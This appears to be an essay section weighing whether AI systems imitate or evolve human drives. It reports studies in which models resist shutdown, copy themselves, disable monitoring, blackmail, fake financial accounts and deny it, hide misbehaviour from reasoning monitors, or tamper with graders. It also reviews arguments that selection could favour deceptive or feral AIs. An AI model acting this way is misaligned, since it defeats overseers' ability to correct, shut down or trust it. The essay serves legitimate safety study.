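Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. The instrumental explanation doesn't easily account for this. If a model's only goal is to finish today's problems, a shutdown now is equally bad whether or not someone restarts it next week. The difference would matter to a human character, but also to a system with goals beyond the maths problems. Palisade suggested another cause, that training on maths and programming rewards models for getting around obstacles.

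### Making survival useful

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's o1 model a strongly worded goal and let it discover that its developers planned to replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2% of these tests. It tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5%, but in less than 1% when the researchers removed the strong wording. Instrumental reasoning predicts this drop, because survival is less useful to a model with less to achieve. The imitation explanation also predicts a drop, because a command to pursue a goal at all costs describes a ruthless character for the model to imitate.

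Anthropic's 2025 study of the blackmail scenario, *Agentic Misalignment*, varied the situation further. According to the highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, it tested 16 models from several developers, all with harmless business goals. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Some models also acted against the company when they faced no threat of replacement but its plans conflicted with their assigned goal. They can't have been protecting their own existence, so this favours instrumental reasoning. Yet some misbehaved when they faced replacement but had no assigned goal that surviving would serve. That favours imitation, or some wish to continue that the model had learned elsewhere.

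Confusion explains less of the blackmail. Chin notes that an explicit instruction not to blackmail anyone reduced the behaviour without ending it. Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test, so it doesn't seem to have been just playing along. Still, Claude, acting as an email assistant, faced a shutdown with a secret to use and a few hours to act, and the researchers had deliberately removed the gentler options. This resembles the plot of a thriller, in which blackmail would be a predictable next step.

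Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen the motive directly in *Survive at All Costs*. They gave models a choice between an ethical act that might lead to their shutdown and a harmful act that would preserve them. A small model, Qwen3-8B, chose the harmful act 8.2% of the time. Telling it that its operation brought great benefits to society raised the rate to 14.6%, and telling it that completing its mission was the most important thing raised it to 46.4%. The statement about its mission also had the larger effect in two other small models, though both effects were smaller than in Qwen3-8B.

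The sentence about the mission came with others warning the model that after a shutdown it would be nothing more than an "inactive, useless entity". Those warnings appeal to a very human fear, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that models protect themselves in order to finish their work. A cleaner test would stress the task in one version and the fear in another.

### Changing the role

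Lu and colleagues also ran a larger test with 1,000 such choices and 20 models. Each model had to write a public thought, which users would see, and an inner thought, which nobody else would see, and make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat chose the harmful act in 0.9% of its public thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.1 were 1.5% and 2.9%, and it refused to choose in about a third of cases.

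Lu and colleagues don't claim that the inner thoughts reveal the models' real goals. Asking a model for a public thought and a different secret one practically tells it to play a hypocrite. Their figures suggest how much the format matters. Llama-3.1-8B chose the harmful act in 45.9% of its inner thoughts, but in only 4.1% of cases when it had to give a single answer. Both formats included the threat of shutdown, and the main difference was the role the model had to play.

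They also conclude that stronger models within a family are more inclined to protect themselves, but their results don't show this consistently. Among the Llama models, the rate rises from 45.9% for the smallest to 64.9% for the middle one, then falls to 41.5% for the largest.

In a more realistic case, the researchers had four models prepare a company's annual accounts and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. Over five runs each, the models reported the results correctly in both profitable years. In the three years of losses, they faked a profit in 31 of 60 reports, and often overwrote the original data as well. Three of the four later denied it, even when the researchers showed them the evidence. Keeping the job would let a model go on doing accounts, so the fraud could be instrumental. Some frightened finance managers have also done the same thing. Repeating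 the test with the same losses but no threat of dismissal would show how much of the fraud comes from the threat.

The role mattered in Masumori and Ikegami's simulated world too, where GPT-4o attacked far less often once it was told that it was a player in a game. They inferred that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But such an instinct shouldn't depend on one sentence about a game when the energy and the risk of death are the same. The change fits imitation better, because castaways and board game players behave differently in stories. The prompt also gave the agents cues for a story, telling them that they could "attack and kill" and asking them to describe their thoughts and feelings. Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference, so that word alone wasn't the cause.

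### Changing what machines read about machines

If models imitate what they read, changing what they read should change their behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop the blackmail. Training a model on situations very like the test made it blackmail less, but Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that it did no better on a separate assessment of its behaviour. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, improved its behaviour more widely, even though this material looked nothing like the tests. According to Chin, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Showing the model examples of good conduct was often not enough, and teaching it to explain the reasons for that conduct helped more.

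The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail to science fiction in the training text. The success of admirable stories in reducing the behaviour is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Such stories might help whatever the original cause was, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin.

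An experiment by Tice and colleagues in 2026 comes closer to showing a cause, because it changed the text that models were first trained on. Marks and colleagues report that adding more descriptions of AIs behaving badly made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding more descriptions of good behavior improved it. We can't tell from this experiment how much of Claude's blackmail came from such writing, and it concerns stories about machines rather than human motives in general. Testing the wider claim would require training a model on human writing without fear or ambition in it.

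Recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original blackmail test. Their motives may have improved, or they may recognise a famous test. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished version was so aware of being tested that it did not blackmail anyone. In newer simulations, Anthropic found agents altering records and hiding a code change, among other things. So fixing the behaviour in the blackmail scenario did not remove the whole problem.

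### Children, trust and profits

Researchers have studied whether models want status much less than whether they want to survive. A few results bear on other human drives, though none is a direct test.

In Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, copies of GPT-4o-mini placed where food was plentiful used 150 units of energy to create a new agent, although nobody had told them to. Offspring do nothing to keep their parents alive, so survival doesn't explain this behavior. It might come from human writing about families. But the instructions listed reproduction among the few things an agent could do, and each agent's status report had a line for its descendants. A model could easily infer from these details that reproduction was the purpose of the exercise.

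In the emotion study, which covered 64 activities, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a very high score of 2465 to being "trusted with something important to someone", compared with 1374 for formatting data into tables. People who want status want this kind of trust, but so do people who like to be useful. When a user called the model basically perfect, it replied that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Its later training seems to have made it less inclined to enjoy flattery, or at least to say that it does.

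When researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a simulated business for maximum profit, it was more ruthless. Marks and colleagues report that it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. It needn't have wanted to dominate rivals to do this, because it was told to maximize profit and both tactics bring in money. A better test of status-seeking would offer something with no further use, like the applause that people in five countries gave up money for. For example, a model could choose between doing a task well with no credit and doing it less well under a grand title. If it kept choosing the title even after learning that nobody would ever see it, neither instrumental reasoning nor a wish to please would explain the choice.

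## Would training or competition make AI systems evolve such drives anew?

A machine that learns ambition from novels copies a drive that evolution produced. But machines might also acquire drives the way animals did, through a process that kept favouring those drives. Training could do this because it adjusts a system towards whatever earns reward, and competition could do it because it affects which systems people copy and which they abandon.

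### Sweetness without sugar

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found enough energy to survive and reproduce. This produced people who like sweet tastes and eventually invented sucralose, a sweetener with almost no usable energy. Someone watching early humans eat fruit and honey would have struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect similar surprises from AI, because developers reward behaviour they like and the AI may end up wanting something that merely accompanied that behaviour during training.

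As long as sweet food was nearly always nourishing, a creature that wanted sweetness ate much the same things as one that wanted energy, so neither had an advantage. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes such drives as substitutes for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids poison that might have killed it, but the substitute works only as long as bitterness goes with poison. The program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests went wrong in a similar way.

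Heylighen doesn't think language models have drives of this kind. An organism dies unless it constantly repairs and feeds itself, whereas a language model produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. This difference is a good reason to doubt that training would give a model anything like hunger, but a weaker reason to rule out drives that help with the tasks developers reward. For example, Palisade suspected that training on maths and programming had taught models to get around obstacles, including being shut down.

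Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued in 2021 that training a network is more like one person's lifetime of learning than like the evolution of a species. Evolution produced brains that can learn, but each person learns a language such as French during their own life. AI developers write the learning algorithm themselves, so training is closer to the learning that each brain does.

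Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, developed this objection in 2023. Evolution can change genes only from one generation to the next, while a brain adjusts itself constantly and most of what it has learned disappears when its owner dies. Evolution therefore had only indirect influence over what people came to want. A training algorithm, by contrast, adjusts the AI's parameters at every step. Pope also drew a different lesson from Yudkowsky's frequent example of the taste for ice cream. Pope argued that people learned to want ice cream because their brains rewarded them for eating it, so developers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

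Byrnes and Pope weaken the case for expecting what AI systems want to differ from what they were trained for as much as a taste for sucralose differs from the reproduction that evolution selected for. But developers can withhold rewards only from behaviour they notice, and people don't always want what their brains reward. A dieter may refuse ice cream, and many people would refuse a wire that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre. Byrnes still worried that a machine that learned as brains do could want things its designers never intended.

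None of this is a reason to expect anger or pride in particular. Those drives were useful to animals with rivals, mates and limited food, and a system that learns to answer questions has none of these. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an AI's unplanned drives are more likely to be strange than familiar. Training should produce something like human aggression only where aggression earns reward, as it did for DeepMind's networks when apples were scarce.

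### Three conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970 what evolution by natural selection requires:

- individuals in a population differ from one another;
- those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce;
- offspring inherit the differences that matter.

These conditions don't require genes or life. Suppose a hundred companies use AI agents to manage subscriptions, and some agents are slightly better at talking customers out of leaving. The companies that use those agents earn more and run more copies of them, and other companies borrow their instructions. After enough rounds, most agents plead with customers to stay, though nobody set out to build agents that do this.

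Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development will meet all three conditions. Companies and armies are under pressure to use whichever systems get results and to hand over more decisions to them, because a cautious organization that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Hendrycks expected that, over time, the most successful AIs would be those that deceive others and gain power.

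He also thought AIs would lack the usual natural reasons to be kind to us. Animals help relatives, who share their genes, and partners who are likely to return the favour. AIs aren't our relatives, and once they are much more capable than us, we may have little to offer in return. Some years earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had voiced a similar fear that selection would favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else".

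Hendrycks used "selfish" as evolutionary biologists often do, to describe behaviour that spreads the individual's own information at the expense of others. An agent can be selfish in this sense without having any feelings about itself. The subscription agents spread because they keep customers, and they could do so without caring whether anyone ran them next year.

### Who chooses the parents?

Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* accepts that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but considers them too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. Dogs also meet these conditions, since they vary, inherit many of their parents' traits and differ in how many offspring they have. But people decide which dogs breed, and they have usually preferred dogs that don't bite them. Even severe selection can produce a gentle animal, as it did with Belyaev's foxes.

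Boudry and Friederich call this domestication. They expect AI to evolve in a similar way because developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They also describe other ways AI may differ from a typical evolving population. Mutations in living things arise by chance, but it isn't clear whether new AI variants will come mainly from copying errors or from deliberate changes by designers. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, whereas living things usually change in small steps. Companies also borrow ideas from their rivals, which mixes the lines of descent and makes it harder for selection to build up a trait within any one line.

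Some arithmetic shows how much difference a breeder can make. Suppose a tendency to make extra copies of itself gives an AI 5% more descendants per generation. Left alone, AIs with this tendency would grow from 1% of the population to half of it in about 94 generations. Now suppose developers refuse to copy any AI that they catch with the tendency. If they catch a share *d*, its relative growth per generation is

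1.05 × (1 − *d*).

This is below 1 when *d* is greater than 1/21, so even careless developers can make the tendency decline if they catch about 5% of these AIs. But if some of the AIs hide it so well that developers catch only 1% of them, the hidden version grows by about 4% per generation.

Domestication can also produce harmful traits when people select for them. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* mentions pit bulls and rottweilers, which breeders selected for aggression towards other animals. An army might likewise choose aggressive AIs. On this account, an animal is domesticated when people control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated because most roam freely and choose their own mates.

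People select which AI systems spread, but no single person directs the process. Millions of users decide which systems to use, and companies respond. If users prefer chatbots that flatter them a little more, flattery will spread even though a human made every choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that even ruthless market competition is not blind selection, and they compare AI with other risky technologies such as aviation. The comparison helps most where failures are as visible as a plane crash, but the user of a flattering chatbot may never notice that anything went wrong.

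Boudry and Friederich make one large exception, for superintelligent AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision. Selection would then favour the AIs best at staying alive and eliminating competitors. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that such AIs could be a grave danger and would resist attempts to switch them off.

### An economy without selfishness

Yudkowsky had already replied to two related arguments in 2001. The first was that selfish AIs would win because self-interest makes markets efficient. He answered that AIs with a common goal could copy whatever makes a market work. For example, a hospital could let its departments bid for scanner time with tokens that nobody wants for their own sake. The bids would show where the scanner was most useful, without anyone having to care about getting rich.

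This works for AIs that share a goal, as the departments of one hospital do, but AIs that belong to rival companies may have no goal in common. Even if each were entirely unselfish in Yudkowsky's sense and served only its owner, they would still compete as much as their owners do.

The other argument was that if programmers used artificial evolution to make an AI, it would come out selfish, as we did. In artificial evolution, programmers generate many programs, test them on a set of problems and copy the best. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would come to value solving the test problems, not itself. An animal has to stay alive and find a mate before it can reproduce, so caring about itself helps it reproduce. The programmers copy the AI, so caring about itself wouldn't raise its score.

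The reply is persuasive about self-regard but less so about what would replace it. An AI that wants to solve the problem, one that wants a high score and one that wants its makers to copy it may all give the same answers in the test. Their behavior would differ only later, when their goals required different actions, just as people's wish for sweetness stopped matching their need for energy.

### A market for sums

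Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tried something close to this with language models. Each simulation ran 20 agents for 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. They all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

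Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one) the agent wrote cost 1 unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt with some variation, and gave the result to a new agent.

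The agents had no memory and never learned the rules of the market, how well they had done or that they could go bankrupt. Claude didn't know the rules either when it rewrote the prompts. So no agent could plan for its own survival, and if the population adapted, it must have done so through selection.

In the market with fines, an agent that is right a share *a* of the time expects to make

100 − 500 × (1 − *a*)

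per round, so it needs to be right 80% of the time to break even. The first agents were right 37% of the time, lost about 215 a round and could expect to be bankrupt after five rounds. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, and the first agents used about 309.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. This control was important because Claude might tend to write more careful or shorter prompts even when nothing rewarded them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version.

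| Rule | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy also rose in the neutral version. With ten runs, this could have been chance, or the rewriting itself may have favoured careful prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, but not the rise in tokens in the market with fines.

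The collapse to 10% is the most interesting result, because nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The model gets long multiplications right more often when it writes out its working, so selecting for short answers also produced wrong ones. Similarly, dog breeders who selected for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. Their prompts included phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

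Pilgrim and colleagues say that these cheap, useless agents resemble the selfish ones Hendrycks described. The resemblance is fairly weak. The agents never met, so they couldn't cheat or rob each other, and the prompts the researchers quote are about arithmetic rather than the agent's own survival. In this respect the result supports Yudkowsky's reply. The result also depends on a customer who pays the same for a wrong answer as for a right one, but such customers exist wherever answers are difficult or expensive to check.

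Pilgrim and colleagues also review experiments in which agents interact. In one from 2026, Ying and colleagues had agents bid against each other for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after reviewing the results. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Yudkowsky had said that human self-promotion evolved among rivals who needed to win support, and the bidding recreated part of that situation. In his account, however, our ancestors believed their own boasts, whereas these agents deceived their customers.

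In an earlier experiment, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play ten generations of a game in which they could give to one another. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while those based on GPT-4o became less so. The selection rules were the same for both, so the effects of competition must depend partly on the starting model.

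### When each machine designs the next

Unlike the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, a seed AI would help design its successors. Harris (2026) addresses this case in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*.

A well-known theorem by Ronald Fisher covers the ordinary case in biology. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness never falls, and in each generation it rises by the variance in fitness divided by the average. Suppose half the members of a population leave 1 descendant each and the other half leave 3. The average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the next generation's average is 2.5. Random mutation can make this result fail, and a machine that redesigns its successor from scratch departs much further from the theorem's conditions.

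Harris pictures all the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has some chance of designing each of its possible successors, and the process never returns to a program it has left behind. People can't choose what a program designs, but they do choose how much computing power its successors get, and Harris calls this amount the program's fitness. If *y* is the amount of each program in the population, then

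*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

*Q*ₙₘ is the chance that program *m* designs program *n*, and *f*ₘ is the fitness of *m*. The amount of a program in the next generation depends on how likely each present program is to design it and how much computing power people give to the designer's successors.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. A program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on. A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations the sizes are 3 and 4, and from then on B's line keeps doubling while A's stays the same. B's line overtakes A's because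 B designs better successors, even though B's own fitness is lower.

Harris proves his main result under two further assumptions. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which he calls η-locking, is that every program has at least some fixed chance η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. The result is that average fitness approaches the highest value that any program in the tree can reach or approach.

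To see why, suppose the limit is 2 and η is 10%. At least a tenth of the successors of unlocked programs become locked copies, so the unlocked part of the population can multiply by at most 1.8 per generation. A locked line with a fitness of 1.9 multiplies by 1.9 and outgrows it. Sooner or later a program with a fitness that high appears, and its locked copies preserve that fitness. Eventually almost the whole population consists of locked copies, which no longer redesign anything.

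The locked copies persist without wanting to. Harris assumes that programs can copy themselves faithfully, but doesn't show that evolution would give them an instinct to do so. His model therefore explains more about which systems become common than about what they want.

Harris's model does show how another unwelcome trait, deception, could spread. Suppose people judge each AI by talking to it, and its fitness is the sum of up to 10 points from real ability and up to 3 from deceiving the judges. Only a system with both at their maximum reaches the highest possible fitness, 13. Under Harris's assumptions, the population approaches this point, becoming as able and as deceptive as it can. The people in the model remain breeders in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since they control every allocation of computing power. They get deceptive machines because they reward deception without knowing it.

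The proof assumes that deception and ability evolve independently. If deceiving people took effort away from useful work, or if the best deceivers designed poor successors, the two might not both reach their maximum. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs, strategic behaviour, the merging of different designs, and AIs' responses to what people do.

He suggests tying computing power to objective tests rather than human judgement, so that systems gain nothing by deceiving a judge. He acknowledges that systems might still exploit flaws in the tests. Pilgrim and colleagues' market illustrates this, since counting tokens is objective, yet it produced agents that were wrong nine times out of ten.

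A bad test could do more harm when an AI directs its own search for improvements. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ordinary selection, populations whose members pass on what they learn, and agents that create several versions of themselves, test them and keep the best. A seed AI would belong to the last group, which adapts fastest if learning works well enough.

Suppose, in Lo and Zhao's model, that one action succeeds in 70% of generations and another in the remaining 30%, and that members who choose wrongly leave no offspring. A lineage then grows fastest if 70% of its members take the first action. If its internal test mistakenly favours an even split, trying more variants only gets it there sooner, and it then multiplies by about 8% less in a typical generation than it could. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake,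 because it acts on actual outcomes rather than on the test, but this may take a long time.

### Has any AI gone feral?

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published "Evolvable AI: Threats of a New Major Transition in Evolution" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. A major transition is a change in how life is organised, such as the step from single cells to bodies made of many cells. In the abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they use "evolvable AI" to mean systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments.

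In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Steels called the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming". Living things mostly depend on useful mutations arising, but an AI could pass on what it had learned and deliberately improve its successors. The three researchers want absolute, centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems. Centralisation would solve the problem of millions of separate breeders, but it would also give whoever ran it a great deal of power.

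Maarten Boudry replied in several places, including a commentary in the same journal titled "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he called it strange that people who worry about AI pay so little attention to natural selection, which has a proven record of producing selfish creatures, and so much to instrumental convergence, which he considers more speculative. He illustrated the danger with Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom becomes two when he splits it with an axe. If the brooms could evolve, those best at dodging the axe would leave the most descendants.

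But Boudry thought Müller and colleagues overstated how close we are to that situation. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that the methods developers now use to evolve prompts and models belong to the breeder scenario, because developers choose the benchmarks and decide at every stage which versions to copy.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, breeders can judge them only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. Suppose a system does something catastrophic once in 10,000 uses. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure is

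0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 90%.

If people then use it a million times a day, they should expect about 100 catastrophes daily. This is a sound objection to relying on domestication alone, and Harris's deceptive machines are another example of how domestication can fail.

Müller and colleagues also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to, and have broken into other computers to do so. They concede that evolution didn't cause this. Copying alone isn't evolution, as Boudry and Friederich had noted about computer viruses, most of which spread without mutating. For selection to build up a trait, the copies must vary, and some must keep reproducing for many generations before anyone deletes them. Still, a system that can break into other computers has somewhere to put its copies, and the early generations of a feral population might be hard to notice.

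The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the danger is uncertain. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and say that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Their rule is stricter because it doesn't let people weigh a measure's cost against its benefit, as the declaration's word "cost-effective" does. Their title says the threat is too grave to leave to intuition, yet part of their case is that they and Hendrycks share the intuition that regulators should act now.

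Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make the more practical suggestion that regulators should have measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. Lewontin's conditions could provide some of the measurements, such as whether a system can copy itself without permission, how much the copies differ, and whether the differences affect how many further copies survive.

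### Why a machine might keep helping people

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would rule the world. He thought they would probably treat us kindly because they would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) ask under what conditions natural selection would lead to what he predicted.

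Even when AIs depend on people, selection favours helping people only if people direct some of the benefit to the AIs that help. Suppose that helpful AIs make people richer, and people then build more data centres that every AI can use. The helpful AIs have spent resources on helping, while their competitors get the same use of the data centres without doing so.

Lo and Zhao base their answer on how AI systems recover from disasters. Copies of the same AI share software and equipment, so one fault can bring them all down at once, and people then decide which to restore. In their model, each copy either helps people, and so reproduces less, or works only to replicate itself. A lineage passes on the proportion of its copies that help.

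Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. In a normal year, a self-directed copy becomes 2 copies and a helpful one becomes 1.5. One year in five, everything fails. People restore every helpful copy and none of the others. If a share *f* of the lineage helps, it grows over five years by

(2 − 0.5*f*)⁴ × *f*.

The last column of the table shows what happens if half of the self-directed copies come back anyway.

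| Share that helps people | Growth if people restore only helpful copies | Growth if half the others also recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 100% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

In the middle column, a lineage that never helps does best in the four good years and then dies out. The most successful lineage has 80% of its copies helping, so selection favours a high but not complete level of helpfulness. In the last column, the lineage that never helps does best. The effect on selection is the same whether the self-directed copies learned to repair themselves or people restored them by mistake.

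Lo and Zhao find that the conditions for helpfulness can weaken over time. AIs may invest in repairing themselves, or become so numerous that people can restore only a small fraction of them. People may also stop checking which systems have been helpful, because checking takes time and money, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, each person does better by leaving it to others.

A limited amount of helpfulness may also not be enough to keep people alive. The model assumes that self-directed AIs harm people, and that the harm grows as AIs become more numerous relative to people. People may die out if AIs can repair themselves. But if AIs depend on people for repairs, a shrinking human population leaves more of them unrepaired, so their numbers fall too and the harm eases before people die out. This outcome is the closest the model comes to Butler's hope, although the human population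 still declines.

These results concern behaviour rather than motives. The model starts with AIs that can work for their own replication and shows when that behaviour would spread. It can't show that competition would create a desire to replicate, and its "helpful" AIs might help for any reason or none.

Lo and Zhao also consider a stricter kind of breeding, in which people restrict every system they judge to be self-directed. Because these judgements are imperfect, an AI can respond by helping, by pretending to help or by evading control. If penalties are weak, it does better by ignoring people, but if they are very strong, it can do better by pretending or evading than by honestly helping. They cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped writing about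 it.

They also cite a test of about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI in 2026. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at another company, Hugging Face. Those agents hadn't evolved through generations of competition, but they show that AI systems can already evade an evaluator, an ability that selection could favour. Lo and Zhao find that even when restrictions make AIs helpful, the helpfulness gradually disappears after the restrictions end, unless people continue to favour the systems that help them.

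## Would leaving out human drives also leave out kindness?

Pity, loyalty and shame seem to be adaptations, as anger is, so Yudkowsky's argument applies to them too. Unless someone built these emotions in, a designed mind would not feel anger at an insult or pity for a drowning child.

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought programmers would have to deliberately build in lasting kindness, but he expected some good behaviour to appear without their help.

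### Allies and friends

Anna helps her neighbour Ben bring in his hay every summer, and he lends her his tractor. One spring Ben breaks his hip and sells the tractor. If Anna was only an ally, she stops coming because he has no tractor to lend her, whereas a friend would still help him, for instance by bringing him dinner.

Yudkowsky expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover that alliances are useful. An AI benefits from staying on good terms with people who have something it wants or who could hurt it, whether it is helpful, selfish, intent only on building a 200-foot cheesecake, or even intent on exterminating humanity. But this holds only among rough equals. An AI that neither needed people nor feared them would have no such reason to treat them well.

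Friendship lasts even when it is no longer useful, and Yudkowsky suggested two reasons why evolution might have favoured this. One is that people are bad at predicting who will be useful later. Suppose several of Anna's neighbours can't help her now. Keeping up with each one takes effort worth 3 units, and half of them will recover and give her help worth 10. If she drops them all, she gains nothing. If she stays loyal to them all, she gains an average of 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2 units per neighbour. If she could tell in advance who would recover and kept up with only those, the average would be 0.5 × (10 − 3) = 3.5. Loyalty does better than giving up on people too soon, but worse than good foresight, which a superintelligent AI might have.

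The other reason is that people prefer friends who won't desert them, and can often tell who those are. Loyalty therefore attracts allies, much as a visible temper deters thieves. An AI that no longer needed allies would lose this benefit too.

So Yudkowsky concluded that programmers would have to build in the lasting kind of friendship. He considered a conditional version, in which the AI would be friendly for ever if people had treated it well while it was weak. He saw no reason why this should be easier to build than unconditional friendliness, and it added the risk that an AI that was only returning a favour might give humanity 1% of the galaxy and keep the rest. He thought that would be a decent outcome, but well short of the best one.

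Mark Waser, an AI researcher who disagrees with Yudkowsky on many points, had more faith in alliance. In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) repeated his earlier argument that an intelligent machine with enough foresight would see that it could ignore other people only until they turned on it. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman had asked in reply what would happen if the machine were too powerful for people to threaten. Waser answered that many different minds do better than one enormous mind, so sociability must win eventually. He admitted, however, that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. Even if he is right about the long run, such a machine could harm people before then.

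### Understanding people without feeling for them

In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky (2009) argued that empathy and sympathy go together in humans because of how evolution built us, so a machine might understand people very well without sympathising with them. We predict other people partly by putting our own minds into a similar state, which he called empathy. Sympathy also makes us smile when a friend smiles and wince when she is hurt. Once our ancestors had the machinery for empathy, sympathy needed only a small change, and it gave them a simple way to help relatives and allies in many different situations. Vampire bats have a narrower arrangement, sharing blood with particular partners.

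A computer could model a person as an engineer models a bridge, without its own state changing to match. To imagine how such a mind would see you, Yudkowsky suggested thinking of yourself as a machine with levers. Some levers produce coins and others fire a bullet, so the machine's owner learns to pull them in the right order. The owner might smile at you if smiling was one of the levers.

He based his account of empathy on mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Researchers disagree about how much these cells contribute to human sympathy. One commenter on the essay, who had Asperger's syndrome, reported no particular problem with sympathy, though it possibly took more conscious effort. The main point doesn't depend on mirror neurons, because predicting someone's pain accurately doesn't by itself give the predictor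 a reason to prevent it.

In language models, representing a motive is less clearly separate from acting on it. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns Claude Sonnet 4.5 had formed for emotions in stories also influenced its own choices. So a system that learns to predict people may acquire something that works like sympathy, though it could acquire something like spite in the same way.

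### How Yudkowsky's conclusion darkened

At sixteen, Yudkowsky believed he could create a friendly AI just by making a powerful self-improving one and letting it go. He didn't acknowledge the problem with this until he was twenty. By 2001 he thought friendliness needed careful design, but he saw the absence of selfishness as good news, because the programmers would have nothing to suppress.

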